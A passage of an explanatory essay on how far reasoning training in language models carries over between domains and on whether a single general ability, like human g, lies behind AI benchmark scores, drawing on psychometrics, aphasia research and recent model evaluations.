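The researchers tested this explanation by making guessing less useful in other ways. Cutting the token limit from about 8,000 to 5,000, or restricting which digits could appear, also made the model derive its answers more often. Adding more functions of MONO's original kind did not have this effect, so variety alone wasn't responsible. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the model's method from its internal state. For MONO, the classifier did better than chance before the model had written a word about the function, as though its method were already fixed, but for MIXED, the classifier succeeded only after the model had gone through the code.

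MIXED was still wrong 78% of the time on the hardest test, although it nearly always chose the right method. Choosing a method and carrying it out are different skills, and more practice with reversible functions improved only the choice. When reversible functions made up three-quarters of the training, the model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate overall. In a sample of 128 difficult problems on which the models disagreed, this model made execution errors on 33%, compared with 24% for the evenly mixed version.

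One of those errors is easy to follow. The function keeps a running total of the digits, retains only the total's last digit at each step, squares that, and outputs the last digit of the square. The model had to find inputs that give 119641. It set up the right equations, worked through the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and answered 102864. That input actually gives 119191. The first three digits are right, and the fourth and fifth, which it never worked out, are wrong. (A correct answer is 102189.)

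A model chooses a method only once but has to get every step right, so small errors add up on longer strings, as they do with mouse clicks. The steps also depend on domain details, such as arithmetic with remainders, that practice in other domains may not cover. Pang and Wang point out that reversible functions, which need only one answer, gave the model less practice at finding several answers.

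Both copies showed the same split on ordinary mathematics, without further training. One problem was to find the number bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. MIXED reduced this to the divisors of 56, went through all of them, and found both bases, 21 and 49. MONO considered only the divisors of 7 and missed one of the bases. On a long polynomial division, though, MONO completed all six steps, while MIXED set the problem up correctly but then lost its place and answered 0.

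On six mathematics tests, the original model averaged 35.1%, MONO 35.9% and MIXED 39.8%. Nearly nine-tenths of MIXED's gain came from three small competition tests, where the gain amounts to nine more correct answers out of 100. The examples are therefore more informative than the average, and the evidence that a method learned on digit strings carries over to mathematics is suggestive at best.

Transfer between methods can also be limited, even within mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on narrow families of problems. The models improved on harder versions of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an octagon. They improved much less on problems that combined two methods they had learned separately, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new approach.

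### Does training teach, or draw out what was there?

When training on one domain does improve another, the model may have learned a general skill, such as checking its work. Or the training may have made the model more reliable at using abilities it already had from pretraining. The difference matters for the argument about scaling because more RLVR on mathematics could keep strengthening a general skill, and so keep improving everything else. If the training only draws out existing abilities, the gains can't go beyond what the model learned in pretraining.

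Giving the untrained model many attempts can reveal hidden abilities. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time. Yue and colleagues found that with enough attempts, untrained models matched trained ones, which suggests that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. Cheng and colleagues, who re-examined this work, saw the same with their 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, where the untrained version caught up at 64 attempts.

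Cheng and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues improved Qwen models' mathematics even when they gave out rewards at random. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the models already had. The effect was much weaker in other families of models. The transfer results call for caution too, since most of them come from Qwen. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on their generated mathematics problems, Qwen's score on the standard MATH test rose by 9.7 points and Llama's by 1.1.

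*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model rating the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an automatic checker (RLVR) did. But training with an automatic checker brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the researchers used.

To get a strong guarantee of a model's accuracy, Zhu and colleagues had to compress everything that training changed in it. For each domain, the entire change fits into fewer than 8,000 bits, about one kilobyte, or half a page of text. The model with this compressed change kept 84–97% of the accuracy of a version trained without the restriction. In SQL, its accuracy rose from about 5% to a guaranteed minimum more than 50 points higher. Zhu and colleagues don't make this argument, but half a page is too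 short to teach SQL, so nearly all of the necessary knowledge must have been in the model already. The training may still have taught it a method, since a short new rule about how to approach problems could fit in that space.

In some results, training does seem to teach models something new. Cheng and colleagues found that on zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining data, the untrained models didn't catch up with the trained ones at any number of attempts tested. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model didn't catch up on AIME either. The researchers caution that these comparisons change with the settings that control how varied a model's attempts are.

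Training on reasoning seems both to draw out abilities a model gained in pretraining and to teach new ones. Most of the gains between domains seem to come from drawing out existing abilities, since they are largest in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, and appear after almost any kind of training. The best evidence of new learning comes from training directly on a domain that pretraining covers poorly, where training on other domains helps very little. These results count against the idea that RLVR on mathematics alone would eventually improve everything, but not against scaling in general, because broader pretraining would give later training more abilities to draw out.

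### From text to pictures

A good test of whether text reasoning helps with tasks such as counting chairs would train a multimodal model only on text problems and then test its vision. The closest work from 2026 trains models on tasks with pictures, as Chen and colleagues did with their BabyVision puzzles, so it can't isolate the effect of text reasoning. It does help explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to improve reasoning more than vision.

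*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examined vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning to act in visual environments. The models got better at answering questions about what they saw, apparently because the language model gave more weight to the visual tokens, not because the tokens had become more accurate. Increasing that weight in a model without this training, while leaving its parameters unchanged, reproduced part of the gain. Here too, training drew out information that the model already had but used too little.

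A reward for right answers gives a model only a weak signal for improving its perception. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) finds that whether a final answer is right depends more closely on the quality of the reasoning than on whether the model saw the picture correctly, and that adding a separate reward for perception helped. In *Gym-V* (2026), a model that had to find the longest path in a picture made little progress from the image alone, but came close to a perfect score when it also received a description in words. Poor perception had been preventing it from learning, and its reasoning could improve quickly once it had the facts.

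If training a model to reason about one kind of text does little to improve its performance on zebra puzzles, which are also text, there is no strong reason to expect that training to help it see photographs more accurately, unless it can zoom in and look again. These results don't rule out transfer from text to vision, however.

### How far small models can speak for large ones

The models in these experiments have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer. Results at this scale depend heavily on which model the researchers choose. Pang and Wang tried two others on their digit-string task before settling on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on familiar problems after training, so its failures on harder ones would have meant little. Qwen3-4B reached 98% after just 20 training steps, which left almost nothing to study. The task was difficult but learnable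 for Qwen2.5-7B, which made it a sensible choice for studying how a method breaks down, but the results can't establish how often the method breaks down in other models.

Training on one kind of reasoning might improve others more in larger models. They learn more in pretraining, so later training has more to bring out, and fewer domains would be as unfamiliar to them as zebra puzzles were to a 7-billion-parameter model. The difference between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on AIME is also weak evidence that RLVR finds more new solutions when it starts from a stronger model. But the domains that gained from training on others, and those that needed their own training, were about the same at both sizes. Zhu and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that their compression works on much larger models, so the kilobyte result may not hold there.

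Companies also have little reason to train on a single domain. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six domains together, it did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. A company that wants its model to solve zebra puzzles can therefore add them to the training mixture. But outsiders who don't know what was in the mixture can't tell how much of the model's skill at one task came from practice at another.

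## Is there one general ability behind test scores, in people or in AI?

Researchers can compare the scores of many finished models, though few outside the large companies can retrain a leading model on one kind of problem and see what else improves. If one general ability lies behind every test, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Psychologists have compared people this way since 1904, and their long argument over the results is a good guide to what such scores can prove.

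### What people's scores have in common

Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at mentally rotating shapes and remembering lists. Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

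Factor analysis is a way of summarising these correlations. It treats each score as partly due to a hidden dimension that the tests share, called a factor, and partly due to something specific to the test. A test's loading, λ, is its correlation with the factor. If one factor accounts for everything that the tests share, two tests correlate at

r = λ₁ × λ₂,

and the factor explains λ² of the variation in each test. With every loading at 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.49, and the factor explains 49% of the variation. Real tests are less tidy, but the general factor in people, known as *g*, typically explains 40 to 50%.

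People can still be much better at some tests than others. When scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.49, people in the top 2% on one will on average be only around the top 15% on the other. Psychologists therefore place a layer of broad abilities below g. The widely used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has about 16 of them, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and short-term memory.

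The general factor is a very stable statistic. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which separately designed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95. But he distinguishes psychometric g, which summarises the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause them. The correlations are good evidence for psychometric g, but that isn't yet evidence that such a capacity exists.

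Factor analysis also can't use a test that all adults pass, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Nearly all adults pass the tasks that are easy for people, almost by definition. So even if g were a single capacity, it wouldn't follow that counting chairs or kicking a ball depends on it.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was that people have different amounts of one underlying capacity, which he called mental energy. Later versions of this explanation identify the capacity with the speed or efficiency of the brain.

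Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no such capacity is necessary. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small processes, which vary independently from person to person, and that each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250. If a score is just the sum of the processes a test uses, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each one uses:

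r = 250 / 500 = 0.5.

This is close to what psychologists observe in people. A factor analysis of these scores would produce a strong general factor (g), even though the example includes no general ability.

On a third account, called mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well meets more new words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. By adulthood, people who read well also tend to have large vocabularies, even if the two abilities were unrelated at first.

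Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed process overlap theory, in which most tests require a few of the same processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind. Someone weak in these will do worse on many otherwise unrelated tests. This resembles the product model, in which one poor ingredient limits the result however good the others are.

All four accounts predict that test scores will correlate positively, so we can't use the correlations to choose between them. Someone who thinks human abilities have several sources can accept everything psychologists have found about g. None of the accounts implies that explicit step-by-step reasoning is what the tests have in common.

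### Losing one ability and keeping another

Brain damage can reveal systems that comparisons between healthy people miss because all healthy people have them.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that the brain processes language separately from other kinds of thought. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Damage to this network can cause global aphasia, in which a person loses all but a small set of words. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. For example, after seeing that 123 becomes 321, they can work out that 456 becomes 654 (New York Times, 2024).

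Brain scans can show that an area is active during a task even when the task doesn't depend on it. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, healthy people's language areas were active when they judged pictures of events, though less than when they judged sentences. But two people with global aphasia, who lacked most of those areas, could tell whether a pictured event was plausible.

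These cases leave open the possibility that language is more fragile than thought. To exclude it, researchers look for people who have kept language but lost the ability to think in some way, which would complete a double dissociation. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that there is evidence of both kinds of loss. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of semantic dementia, a degenerative disease. Patients can still speak but lose everyday knowledge, such as that pumpkins are usually orange, even when they are tested with pictures. This separates language from knowledge of the world, but not specifically from reasoning.

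The best candidate for a brain network behind reasoning is the multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes. It is active during logic, mathematics and reading code. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that it is also active when people use working memory, hold back a response or switch attention. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, researchers gave 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver chooses the piece that completes a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and damage on the right, the side opposite most people's language areas, had the larger effect. The result supports a role in reasoning for the frontal part of the network more than for the parietal part.

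The evidence on aphasia is mixed. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, patients sorted cards by a rule they had to discover. About 70% completed at least two of the six categories, but no one with a severe language impairment did. When patients had to put pictures in order, nine of the ten best performers had no aphasia. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well at both tasks, so the researchers accept that grammar and reasoning are independent, but they doubt that reasoning is independent of understanding what words mean.

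Patients can score poorly in both language and reasoning even if the two depend on separate systems. A large stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas, and a patient who doesn't understand speech may do badly on a reasoning test because they don't understand the instructions. A few clear cases of patients who can still reason after losing language are therefore more informative than many patients who have lost both. They show that reasoning can survive the loss of language, but not that language never helps.

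The brain seems to have a system, the multiple-demand network, that contributes to many kinds of difficult problem, along with more specialised systems such as the one for language. This fits process overlap well, although a follower of Spearman could say that the multiple-demand network is the general capacity. Either way, adult human abilities depend on more than one system. This doesn't show that the systems develop separately, since one learning process could produce both kinds.

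Mahowald and colleagues doubted that a single model trained only to predict words would master reasoning, citing GPT-4's mistakes with large numbers. They expected AI to need separate modules, which designers might build in or training might produce. Today's leading models also go through reinforcement learning, so their success in mathematics doesn't refute the doubt about prediction alone. But developers didn't have to copy the brain's division of labour to get one network that produces both fluent English and new theorems, though specialised parts may have formed inside it.

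### How two unrelated skills can look like one

To apply factor analysis to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. But people aren't released in a series in which developers try to make each one better than the last. Suppose that companies release four models a year, and that each model takes a translation test and a chess test:

| Translation, chess | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
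|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20, 20 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 |
| Model B | 30, 20 | 60, 50 | 90, 80 |
| Model C | 20, 30 | 50, 60 | 80, 90 |
| Model D | 30, 30 | 60, 60 | 90, 90 |

Within any one year, the two skills are unrelated. If a model scored 30 in translation in the first year, we can't predict from that whether it scored 20 or 30 in chess. But across all 12 models the correlation is 0.96, because both scores rise every year.

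A common technique, principal component analysis, puts the scores on the same scale and then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. With two tests that correlate at r, it accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is 98% here. If we subtract each year's average first, the correlation falls to zero and the component's share to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests. (These shares tend to be higher than those from factor analysis, which sets aside what is specific to each test.)

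Someone who saw only the 98% might conclude that translation and chess depend on one ability, when in fact developers had worked on both.

### One factor or three?

Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models from the public site Hugging Face on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor explained about 66% of the variation, considerably more than g explains in people.

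Measurement accounts for part of the difference. People get tired, and their tests have fewer questions, so chance affects their scores more. Ilić and Gignac suggest that tests for people have a reliability of perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, meaning that about 75 to 80% of the variation in scores isn't due to chance. At a reliability of 0.78, the observed correlation of 0.48 for people corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.61. The AI tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, so their observed correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.75. On these figures, chance explains a little under half of the gap between people and models.

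The choice of tests also matters. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, and the three that measured knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, which is almost like counting one test three times. Even with such similar tests, a single factor didn't fit the scores well, so Ilić and Gignac had to add another factor for knowledge and reading.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 earlier models on 27 tasks, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together, these factors explained 82% of the variation. The labels are only approximate, since spotting toxic comments was grouped with reasoning, while two tests of deduction were only weakly connected to it. The statistical fit was also poor, which isn't surprising with barely more models than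 tasks.

The most useful finding is that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). A single ability couldn't explain both differences. Larger models, however, tended to be better on all three factors.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a general factor could sit above them, as g sits above broader abilities in people.

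Epoch AI compared models' scores on newer benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between those of different kinds. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Epoch AI warns that differences in release date inflate these correlations. METR's time horizon scores, for example, cover models released from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

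### Is the general factor only size?

Size could have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, it fell to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between tests in people.

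Kearns also concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, because its share of what the tasks have in common fell from 72% to 41% in a statistical model that included size. But that analysis also converted the scores to a different scale. When Kearns made the conversion and left size out, the share was again 41%. So the conversion explains the fall, and including size made almost no difference.

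A general factor that reflects model size would still matter for the argument about scaling. If larger models are better at nearly everything, then scaling up pretraining improves many skills together, as its supporters expect. But it's unclear whether size itself causes the improvement, because companies usually also train larger models on more and better data.

### The deep world and the contingent world

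Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which a single dimension would dominate the scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The translation and chess example is a small-scale version of the contingent world.

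In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight. SimpleBench, the text-based test on which ordinary people had beaten the leading models, has a weight of 0.27. This is the same as the weight of LiveBench, a broad test of language models, and close to that of the main part of FrontierMath, at 0.25. Models that were better at very hard mathematics were generally better at these easy questions too. If the easy questions depended on something that models good at mathematics lacked, SimpleBench should have had a clearly lower weight.

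The second component is the largest pattern left after removing the first, and its statistical significance is borderline. It separates tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work by itself from two vision tests, VideoMME and VPCT, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, while OpenAI's models score lowest.

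Vision may not be separate from general ability, even though neither vision test is among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the first component's weight. The hardest mathematics is on the same side as the vision tests, and OSWorld, one of the computer tests at the opposite end, also requires a model to find things on a screen. A boundary between seeing and reasoning would not produce this arrangement, but Anthropic's priorities could, since the company had concentrated on models that write code and act by themselves.

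Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claude's strength in coding had not made it exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has now become much stronger at advanced mathematics, but this could have happened in either world, since Anthropic might have raised a general ability or worked on mathematics directly.

Developers' spending is better evidence, because they pay heavily for specialised training data from particular industries, which would make little sense if any good training improved everything. Even this isn't decisive, since data bought for one industry might turn out to help far beyond it. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether its scores follow the main component. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual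 for it. Experiments that train a model on one domain and test it on others avoid this problem. Their results are mixed, and place small models somewhere between improving at everything and improving only in the domain they were trained on.

In the contingent world, developers could keep raising every score for as long as they could afford the data and computing power for each skill. But more training in one skill alone, such as mathematics, would improve most other skills little or not at all.

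### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer examined how the general factor changes over time, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing. On four benchmarks covering knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among seven models from the next six months, it accounted for 80%. After reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived, the share fell to 64%.

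That last period has only four models, too few to test whether the fall was due to chance. Krakauer's comparison of the two earlier periods is more reliable, because it has seven models in each and adds graduate-level science as a fifth benchmark. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between those periods. But both came before the reasoning models, so those models can't have caused this fall.

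He attributes it to companies taking different approaches, for example by training some models specifically for coding. There is a simpler possibility. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach the maximum, the differences between them shrink. Suppose that models differ in general ability by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each benchmark adds unrelated variation of 5 points. Any two benchmarks then correlate at

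15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90,

and the first component of five such benchmarks accounts for 92% of the variation. If the differences in general ability shrink to 8 points and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.72 and the share to 78%. That is almost exactly the fall Krakauer found, without any model becoming more specialised. No second component passed his statistical test in either period.

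His correction for release dates is more informative. Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation before he subtracted the steady improvement over time, and 77% after. If the five skills had been unrelated apart from that improvement, the share would have fallen to around 20%, or somewhat more by chance. So newer models being better doesn't fully explain the general factor. The factor could still come from a contingent world, though, because a company may release its best model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the best model will usually have had more training of every kind.

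Krakauer also looked at the correlations that remained after he removed the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so removing it forces the remainders of each model's five scores to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

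The correlations that stayed positive were between competition mathematics and graduate science, and between school mathematics and coding. Models may have narrower groups of skills below the general factor, as people do, but 19 models is a small sample for establishing this.

### Elementary tests

If most benchmarks measure roughly the same thing, a strong general factor may reflect the choice of benchmarks more than the models' abilities. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) had this worry in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, where they found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. They then built NeuroCognition, three tests adapted from those psychologists use to study particular mental abilities, and gave it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

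One test uses Raven's matrices, shown as pictures or as patterns of letters and symbols. In another, the player opens boxes to look for a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, so a good player keeps track of which boxes could still hold it. In the third, the player sorts cards and has to work out whether to match them by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning.

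The models did better with text than with pictures on all three tests, and the best of them matched or exceeded people on the text versions. On the matrices, people did better with pictures. They solved about 81% of the picture puzzles in an earlier study but only 43 to 44% of the symbolic ones, so the symbolic puzzles were not easy for them. The samples were small, with 9 people for the symbolic puzzles and 11 for each of the other tests.

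In the box test, people's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had that record, and several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, whereas models struggle to use information they already have.

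One of their own results suggests another explanation. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when it also received text, although the text added no information beyond what the pictures showed. Since the model played almost perfectly with a written description, it could work with the information, and its difficulty was probably in reading the pictures.

Across the ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, so even these elementary tests mostly follow the general factor. The picture version of Raven's matrices seems to be an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. But with ten models at most, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result fits either a separate visual ability or a fairly strong connection to everything else.

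The models date from 2025, and Haznitrama and colleagues limited them to 4,000 thinking tokens per turn in the box and card tests. Newer models are much better at processing images, so the specific scores are out of date.

Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were hard for models and people. Versions that were hard for one person were usually hard for another, with a median correlation of 0.79 between two people's scores. GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's scores correlated with people's about as strongly (0.72 and 0.79), but the other eight models' scores showed no correlation or tended towards the reverse order. A model's high or low rank on a general factor can therefore have little to do with what makes a task hard for people.

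### Scoring abilities one at a time

The result of a factor analysis depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. If researchers add a hundred weak models or drop the vision tests, the general factor will look stronger even though no model has changed. Researchers can instead decide in advance which abilities to measure and score each one separately.

The 2025 paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates questions on 18 scales, called ADeLe, which measure, for example, how much attention, logical reasoning or specialist knowledge a question demands. A language model rates each question from 0 upwards on every scale, following written descriptions of the levels. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as ability (θ) equals difficulty (b) at a 50% success rate in the Rasch model.

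Suppose a system correctly answers half of the questions that require level 5 mathematical reasoning, but reaches that success rate in spatial reasoning only at level 2. These levels don't depend on which other models took the test or when they came out, so the problem with translation and chess doesn't arise. But most questions make several demands at once, and if every question that needs a lot of spatial reasoning also needs a lot of knowledge, a failure could be due to either. Choosing 18 scales also doesn't prove there are 18 separate abilities, since the scores on them may still rise together.

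Dan Hendrycks and colleagues apply the psychology of human intelligence more directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They test ten areas taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, visual processing, and storing long-term memories. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

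The separate scores are more informative than the total. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in memory would score 90%, but it couldn't do a job that required remembering last week. Adding up the scores lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but in many jobs the areas combine more like the ingredients of the product model.

The ten areas also come from research on how people differ, which is a sensible starting point but may not be the best way to divide up a machine's abilities. They cover only mental abilities, so a system could score 100% without being able to fold a shirt.
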